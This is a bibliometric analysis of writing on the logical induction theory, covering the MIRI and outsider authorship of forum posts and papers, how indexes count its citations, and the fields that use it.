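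Mennen's June 2018 post on logical uncertainty and Wentworth's August 2019 post on markets are also hard to classify by affiliation, because it is unclear whether either author had ties to MIRI at the time.

| Who counts as an insider | Posts (of 28) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the time, sole author | 10 | 36% |
| The same, plus the transcribed talk | 11 | 39% |
| Plus affiliates (Kosoy in 2017, Diffractor in 2018) | 14 | 50% |
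| Plus the three uncertain posts | 17 | 61% |
| Plus Demski's posts as former staff | 19 | 68% |

The best estimate is that MIRI staff wrote 39 percent of the posts, and that staff and affiliates together wrote 50 percent. The main uncertainty is how to classify Diffractor. Another nine posts, 32 percent of the total, came from people with no documented tie to MIRI when they wrote them. Only two of the 11 authors were ever on staff, and the staff share is high because those two wrote a lot.

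### Who did the mathematics

The 28 posts range from new theorems to a link to a video. Six are extensions: Garrabrant's posts on trusting limits and on convexity, Kosoy's and Mennen's generalizations, Diffractor's oracle inductor, and Wentworth's market theorem. A further three clearly apply the theory to another problem: Garrabrant's post on two obstacles, Diffractor's asymptotic decision theory, and the 2025 announcement.

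The 2025 paper qualifies because the agent in its algorithm forms beliefs using a market whose prices stop any bettor from earning without limit. Each of the agent's models gives a set of possible probability distributions for the outcome of a decision. The paper bounds how much worse the agent does than it could have done, and the agent reaches the upper bound by balancing acting on its beliefs against exploring. The authors call the market "Garrabrant induction", so a search for "logical induction" could miss the paper.

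Another eight posts count as applications if the term is used loosely, though some were judged only by title. They include Demski's posts on updateless decision theory, HCH and radical probabilism, Garrabrant's on self-prediction, and both parts of *Market Logic*. The remaining 11 are explanations, questions, a history and a few posts that may only mention logical induction.

| Type of post | Staff | Affiliate | Uncertain | Former staff | Outsider | Total |
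|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensions and clear applications | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Possible applications | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Explanations, questions and others | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| All | 11 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 28 |

Outsiders wrote seven of the 11 posts in the last group but only one of the nine in the first, Mennen's post of August 2017. Adding the possible applications to the first group makes it two of 17, the second being Donald Hobson's cartoon guide to optimizing with a logical-induction oracle. The count rises to three if Wentworth was also an outsider. The numbers are so small that moving a couple of posts between rows could change any percentage by ten points. But it would take much larger changes to reverse the overall pattern, which is that people at or near MIRI extended the theory and people elsewhere mostly explained it or asked about it.

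### Years and venues

| Year | Staff | Affiliate or uncertain | Former staff | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from 12 September) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2020 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
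| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 (to 18 March) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the posts (15) date from 2018 to 2020. Wentworth published the last of the six extensions in August 2019, unless one counts *Market Logic* as an extension. The count excludes eight unrelated posts. If it included them, 2025 would tie with 2018 as the busiest year.

The last staff post is *Radical Probabilism*, from August 2020. MIRI wrote in its 2024 end-of-year update that it scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while rethinking its strategy in 2021 and 2022, which fits the dates better than other explanations. Neither its departure from the field nor its limits on publication can explain why the posts stopped, since they ended almost four years before the departure in 2024, and five of the 11 came after MIRI announced the limits in November 2018. Some work also continued in private. When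 Demski left MIRI, he wrote that his time there had made him somewhat burned out on highly secretive research, and that he thought secrecy slowed research by cutting off feedback. He hoped to write more on the two forums, and the *Market Logic* posts followed.

Dates are a safer guide than site labels for coding the posts by venue. GreaterWrong labels every entry as a Less Wrong link, and Less Wrong puts an Alignment Forum label on Garrabrant's post on the two obstacles, although the post appeared 18 months before that forum opened.

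| Where and when | Staff | Affiliate | Uncertain | Former staff | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAFF, to the end of 2017 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Old and new forums, January to 28 October 2018 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Less Wrong and Alignment Forum, from 29 October 2018 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Outsiders wrote two of the 11 posts published before the Alignment Forum launched (18 percent) and seven of the 17 published since (41 percent). Hobson wrote four of those seven.

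### Formal papers

Of the six formal papers that build on or explain the theory, only the 2025 one has an entry under the tag. Counting papers therefore gives a nearly independent check on the posts.

| Paper | Year | Venue | Authors' ties to MIRI | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, on incomplete models | 2017 | Preprint | 1 affiliate | Application |
| Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* | 2019 | Preprint | 2 staff | Exposition |
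| Oesterheld and colleagues, on bounded rationality | 2023 | TARK | 1 staff, 2 outsiders | Application |
| Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, on unverifiable bets | 2024 | Preprint | 2 outsiders | Extension |
| Diffractor and (probably) Kosoy, on robust decisions | 2025 | Preprint | 2 uncertain | Application |
| Dragonevskiy, on language models | 2026 | Preprint | 1 outsider | Loose application |

Counting each author once per paper gives 11 authorships. Staff account for three (27 percent) and outsiders for five (45 percent). Without *Embedded Agency*, the only exposition, staff account for one of nine.

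All five author places held by outsiders are on papers from 2023 or later, when staff had stopped posting under the tag. There were few academics, but they did technical work, unlike most of the outsiders on the forums. The count depends heavily on which papers are included. Dropping Dragonevskiy's paper, which fits least well, leaves outsiders with four of ten author places.

### What the tag gets wrong

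Readers apply the tags, and they miss some posts. An April 2024 copy of Less Wrong's *Agent Foundations* page shows that a user called niplav had just added *UDT1.01: Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* to that topic, but nearly two years later nobody had added it to "Logical Induction". Without it, the count has no posts for 2024. Adding it, Garrabrant's post on universal inductors, *Logical inductor lemmas* and Diffractor's second post on asymptotic decision theory would bring the total to 32 posts. Staff wrote at least 12 of these and at most 14, depending on who wrote the two that are hard to place. The staff share would then be between 38 and 44 percent, so the omissions hardly affect it.

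A different omission tilts the result towards MIRI, because the Less Wrong tag doesn't cover work published elsewhere, including the early explanations by Yuan, Aaronson and Garriga Alonso. Including those three gives outsiders 12 of 31 items (39 percent) and staff 35 percent. A full search of mathematics blogs, lecture notes and seminar lists would probably raise the outsiders' share further, mostly by adding explanations.

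Counting posts also treats a one-minute note like a long essay. By GreaterWrong's estimate, the two Garrabrant posts of September 2016 take a minute each to read, and *Radical Probabilism* takes 35. All 28 posts take 226 minutes, with 95 (42 percent) for the staff posts and 80 (35 percent) for the outsiders'. Weighting by length therefore changes little overall, though three long posts, by Mark Xu, Alex Flint and Peter Chatain, make up 72 of the outsiders' 80 minutes. Reading time is also a poor measure of mathematical content. The convexity post settles a question in a minute, and the one-minute announcement of the 2025 paper represents a paper with 13 pages of results and many more of proofs.

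### Why so much of it came from MIRI

One explanation is that few people outside MIRI were interested. If so, newcomers should be rare in every period and venue. Apart from Wentworth, the tagged posts have six outside authors. Mennen first appears in 2017, Parth Athley in 2018, Hobson in 2019, Xu and Chatain in 2021, and Flint in 2022. That is roughly one newcomer a year, with none after 2022, which is consistent with low interest.

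Interest in MIRI's wider programme was growing while the theory was new. The summer fellows programme that MIRI helped run had 50 applicants for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. Probably few of those applicants cared about logical inductors in particular, but they might have taken up the subject, and almost none of them appears in the list. Similarly, Demski's 2018 post on the practical lessons of logical induction was among his most appreciated, but two years later he did not feel that many people had absorbed them.

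Another possibility is that the work appeared in places outsiders didn't read. In that case their share should have risen after the Alignment Forum launched and shared its posts with Less Wrong, and it should be higher in papers than on forums. Both are true. Their share was 18 percent before the launch and 41 percent after it, and they hold 45 percent of the author places on papers. But of the new outsiders' seven posts since the launch, only Hobson's cartoon guide might count as an application. The better venue seems to have attracted readers and explainers, but hardly anyone who wanted to prove things. The share also rose partly because staff stopped writing follow-ups after 2020.

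The last explanation is recruitment, but MIRI has rarely hired outsiders who became interested after the preprint. Of the six outside authors, only Mennen later appears among MIRI's people, at the 2018 workshop. The other five are on neither staff page. MIRI hired Benson-Tilsen full time in June 2017, according to its staff page, but he had already helped write the preprint and has no tagged post.

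All 11 staff posts from before the preprint are by Garrabrant and Demski, who both began as outsiders. If MIRI had hired neither of them and they had kept writing at the same rate, the staff share would be zero. Kosoy has pointed out that MIRI first set out and promoted the agent foundations agenda, so the people most interested in these problems had one obvious employer.

However, hiring two enthusiasts doesn't explain why so few others followed them. Low interest in *extending* the theory explains that better, although the scores of Xu's and Flint's guides show considerable interest in reading about it. MIRI undid the hiring when it closed the team in 2024, which allows a small test. If MIRI had been absorbing a steady supply of new researchers, some of them should have appeared as independent authors since then. But the three relevant posts of 2025 are by Demski, Diffractor and probably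 Kosoy, who had all been writing about logical induction since 2018 or earlier.

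## How often the work is cited, and in which fields

Two sites that aggregate bibliographic data list 39 citations (as of April 2026) and 35 citations (undated) for the preprint of *Logical Induction*. Citations should capture more of the theory's reach than a count of follow-ups, because most people who find a theory useful never publish an extension of it.

Both totals are second-hand. A first-hand figure would have to come directly from an index such as Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or zbMATH, with the date it was read. Adding the two totals would probably count many citing works twice. If 39 is about right, the preprint received roughly four citations a year in its first nine and a half years.

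That rate is low for a theory that Aaronson hoped several disciplines would take up. But it also depends on how the indexes treat forum posts and multiple versions of the same work.

### One result, several records

The preprint, *Logical Induction*, and the TARK paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), have separate records in both dblp and arXiv. The second arXiv record exists because the publisher of the proceedings posted the TARK paper there on 27 July 2017. The titles share only the word "logical", so software that matches versions by title will probably miss the connection.

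Suppose 30 works cite only the preprint, 6 cite only the TARK paper and 4 cite both. An index that lists the versions separately will show 34 citations for the preprint and 10 for the TARK paper, which add up to 44 even though there are only 40 citing works. An index that merges the versions will show 40, or 39 if one of the citing works is the TARK paper itself, which refers readers to the preprint. The totals of 39 and 35 could differ solely because of how versions are counted, or because one total is older.

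Small errors in references make it harder to match citations to papers. Critch calls the preprint "Logical Inductors" in *Selected papers*, the publications page on his website. The reference he offers readers to copy has the right title but separates the five authors with commas. BibTeX, the program that formats such references, requires the word "and" between authors and uses commas to divide a single name, so it will treat the five people as one. The arXiv record of the TARK paper credits Garrabrant and "14 other authors", apparently because the software counted parts of the five authors' affiliations as people. Stafforini's online bibliography dates the preprint to 2020, probably because the last arXiv version came out that December.

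An index can often match a citation despite one of these errors, because the arXiv number still identifies the preprint. But each error makes the index more likely to lose the citation or create a second record for the same work.

zbMATH, which covers mathematics, has a record for the TARK paper. The copy on the MaRDI portal, a site for mathematical research data, is *A formal approach to the problem of logical non-omniscience* (2021), and it carries the date 14 December 2021, more than four years after the conference. This may be the day zbMATH added the paper and not a publication date. Anyone who took it for the publication date would calculate far too high a rate of citations per year.

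The versions also have different arXiv categories. Garrabrant and colleagues filed the preprint primarily under artificial intelligence and also under logic and probability, while the TARK paper is listed only under logic in computer science. An index that takes a paper's field from its arXiv category will therefore put the same theory in AI or in logic, depending on the version.

### What an index leaves out

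OpenAlex is a free index of hundreds of millions of scholarly works, such as journal articles, books, datasets and theses. Many other sites use its data, sometimes with their own rules. One of them, Rankless, publishes profiles of researchers. It explains on another scholar's page that it counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. If 39 papers cite the preprint and 15 of them have not yet been cited, Rankless will show 24. This rule especially lowers counts in small subjects, where many papers have no citations, and for recent work in any subject.

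Rankless' *Andrew Critch* shows how little such a profile can reveal about one paper, since it probably either omits *Logical Induction* or gives it hardly any citations. The profile lists 11 papers and 63 citations for Critch, who co-wrote the preprint. Six of the 11 entries have no title, but none has more than 28 citations. Rankless chooses top collaborators by the citations to their joint papers, and none of Critch's four co-authors on *Logical Induction* is among the ten it names.

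Rankless's breakdown by field doesn't help either. It compares five fields, the largest of which is management science and operations research, with 28 citations. The five figures add up to 88, but he has only 63 citations in total, so the categories must overlap. Most of the citations may have nothing to do with logical induction. Rankless also warns of incomplete records and difficulty telling authors apart.

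A better method is to use OpenAlex's own search tools, which can filter works by what they cite. One could request every work that cites any version of the result, remove the duplicates and sort the rest by hand. This would give a dated total and a list of the works counted, but only for the kinds of documents that OpenAlex collects.

### Forum posts

A citation search would miss most of the discussion of logical induction. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) catalogued research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Of its 358 web items, 161 were posts on the Alignment Forum (106), Less Wrong (38) or the EA Forum (17). They gave citation counts for nearly all the papers, but forum posts don't collect citations on Google Scholar.

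Oesterheld and colleagues cite Garrabrant's 2017 forum post on the two obstacles as the starting point for their refereed paper, but no standard citation count includes that citation. Counts for the preprint also leave out the posts that discuss it. If the 28 tagged follow-ups had been indexed papers that each cited the preprint, they would have raised a total of 39 citations to as many as 67.

In the discussion under the announcement, one of the database's compilers suggested using comment and upvote counts to find the most notable posts. For logical induction, these counts mostly measure popularity, since *Radical Probabilism* scored far higher than the posts with new theorems.

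Safety researchers may also have been moving towards formats that the indexes don't cover. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical safety papers from safety organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. With papers from elsewhere included, the count fell from 92 to 82. When they included web content, it rose from 125 to 161. They cautioned that their selection of blog posts was haphazard and that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a paper. The pandemic and delays in finding recent papers may also have contributed to the fall in papers.

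Apart from blog posts, MIRI's only 2020 papers in the database were ones it had first released as preprints several years earlier. MIRI's researchers were the people most likely to cite logical induction, and by then they were publishing very few new papers.

### Comparing the preprint with other safety papers

The database also ranks the most cited safety papers of each year from 2016 to 2020, and its compilers released a spreadsheet that readers can sort by year and citations. Readers can use it to compare the preprint with other 2016 safety papers, using counts from December 2020. This is fairer than comparing totals from different indexes, because older papers have had longer to gather citations and Riedel and Deibel took nearly all their numbers from the same source.

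The database's compilers collected citation counts from Google Scholar with a plugin for Zotero, a reference manager, and filled gaps by hand. They noticed a couple of cases where the plugin had confused one paper with another. The plugin also didn't provide citation dates, so the database cannot show whether interest in a 2016 paper was growing or fading by 2020.

The compilers' rule for dates is a particular problem for logical induction. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date once the work was formally published. They give the example of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, which they counted as a 2020 paper although it had been available since at least 2017. *Logical Induction* would move from 2016 to 2017 if they treated the TARK paper as its published form. If they treated the two as separate works, the preprint would stay in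 2016 and the citations might be split between the two years.

The ranking also depends on what counts as safety research. Borderline papers, such as those on driverless cars or on explaining what neural networks do, have wider audiences and can dominate the top of the list. The compilers suggest that readers work down from the top and skip papers they consider insufficiently focused on safety. The preprint's rank would then depend on which papers each reader skips.

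Riedel and Deibel write that measuring research by counting papers or citations has "massive" drawbacks. At best, they write, citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. For logical induction, citations are a poor guide even to the amount of discussion, because so much of it took place on forums.

A total of 39 citations is still low enough to show that the theory has not become a standard tool in machine learning. Researchers in that field publish thousands of indexed papers a year, so a standard tool would have hundreds of citations or more, and lost references could not plausibly account for the difference. Soares likewise said in 2018 that the field was not using the theory. The total is much weaker evidence about its use in a small field such as the study of logical uncertainty, where four citations a year could come from most of the people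 working on the subject.

A list of citing works is also more useful than a count of them, because it can include papers that a topic search would miss, such as Kosoy's on incomplete models.

### Nine works, by field

The six formal papers that build on or explain the theory make up most of a small sample of the academic literature. Three more works discuss it in passing: *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long survey of research directions; *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which compares logical induction with another way of estimating; and the invitation *Math for AI safety*. The sample covers only a fraction of the works counted in the totals of 39 and 35.

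| Work | Year | Field | Use of logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, on incomplete models | 2017 | Machine learning | Application |
| Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* | 2019 | AI safety | Exposition |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | AI safety | Mention |
| Oesterheld and colleagues, on bounded rationality | 2023 | Economics and game theory | Application |
| Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, on unverifiable bets | 2024 | Logic and theoretical computer science | Extension |
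| *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* | 2024 | Logic and theoretical computer science | Mention |
| Diffractor and (probably) Kosoy, on robust decisions | 2025 | Machine learning | Application |
| Dragonevskiy, on language models | 2026 | Machine learning | Loose application |
| *Math for AI safety* | 2026 | AI safety | Brief exposition |

Three of the nine works are in AI safety, three in machine learning, two in logic and theoretical computer science, and one in economics and game theory. All three safety works describe the theory, and the works that use it technically are all in other fields.

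However, this result depends on coding each work by its subject. Riedel and Deibel instead counted a paper as AI safety if concern about advanced AI had motivated it, even if the text never said so. They excluded papers that people would probably have written without that concern. Under their rule, both of Kosoy's papers and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations*, which came out of the Alignment Research Center's programme, would probably move to AI safety. The safety total would then rise from three to six, or to seven if the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues also qualified. That is arguable, since one of its three authors worked at MIRI but its subject is rational choice in general.

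A third of the sample is about AI safety, and at least two thirds is motivated by it. The two-thirds figure is a better guide to who cares about the theory, and the one-third figure is a better guide to where its methods are useful. Three of the five extensions and applications are about learning or prediction, which is unsurprising because the theory's main construction combines many forecasters into one.

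The sample contains no philosophy papers, although logical omniscience is an old problem in philosophy. Mercier and colleagues study a closely related question about computable probabilities, but that does not amount to using the theory. With only nine works in the sample, the absence of philosophy papers is weak evidence. If one in ten citing papers were philosophical, a random sample of nine would contain none about 39 percent of the time.

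The sample isn't random either. It includes most of the papers known to use the theory but very few of those that mention it in a sentence, which are harder to find and less interesting. Five of the nine works extend or apply the theory, but the proportion among all citing works must be much lower. At least two of the nine share an author with the preprint, since Garrabrant co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and Critch co-wrote the survey. Only one of the other seven is about AI safety.

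### Mentions and real uses

In their survey, Critch and Krueger discuss logical induction as a model of bounded rationality, and credit it with avoiding the mistake of treating the result of a fixed calculation as a random event. Suppose a reasoner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a remote digit of π is 7. The chance that two correct calculations of the digit both give 7 should also be 10 percent, because the digit is the same each time. A reasoner who made the mistake might treat the calculations as independent random events and say 1 percent.

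They then point out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a particular task. They write that "progress on bounded rationality could be made by improving the Garrabrant model". Their practical reason was that a theory that could predict the outcome of a machine-learning experiment would make it unnecessary to run the experiment. The citation is a mention, because they identify the problem but don't work on it.

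Three years later, Oesterheld and colleagues proved a bound on the total computing time their own bounded agent needs. This answers part of the complaint, though for a different kind of agent. The bound does not show how long the agent will take to learn any particular task, because the main guarantees still hold only in the long run.

The tone of a citation is a poor guide to how much an author relies on the work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call logical induction the "crown jewel" of its subject, but their paper counts as an extension because they rebuild the inductor's market around a new kind of share. Kosoy's 2017 paper has no such praise, yet her main proof depends on the market construction.

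A more reliable test is whether a definition or proof in the citing paper would need replacing if logical induction were removed. The papers by Kosoy, by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, and by Diffractor pass, although the older method of defensive forecasting might have worked for Kosoy's. The paper by Oesterheld and colleagues is a less clear case, since they took the idea of testing competitors from logical induction but built an agent that works without an inductor. Dragonevskiy's paper fails because its test for language models needs only the much older idea of a guaranteed profit.

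The four papers other than Dragonevskiy's all appeared before April 2026. If they were the only serious uses among the 39 citations on the aggregator's page, they would make up about 10 percent. The true share could be higher, because other papers may also use the theory, or lower, because an index that lists the versions separately might record Kosoy's citation under the TARK paper instead of among the 39.
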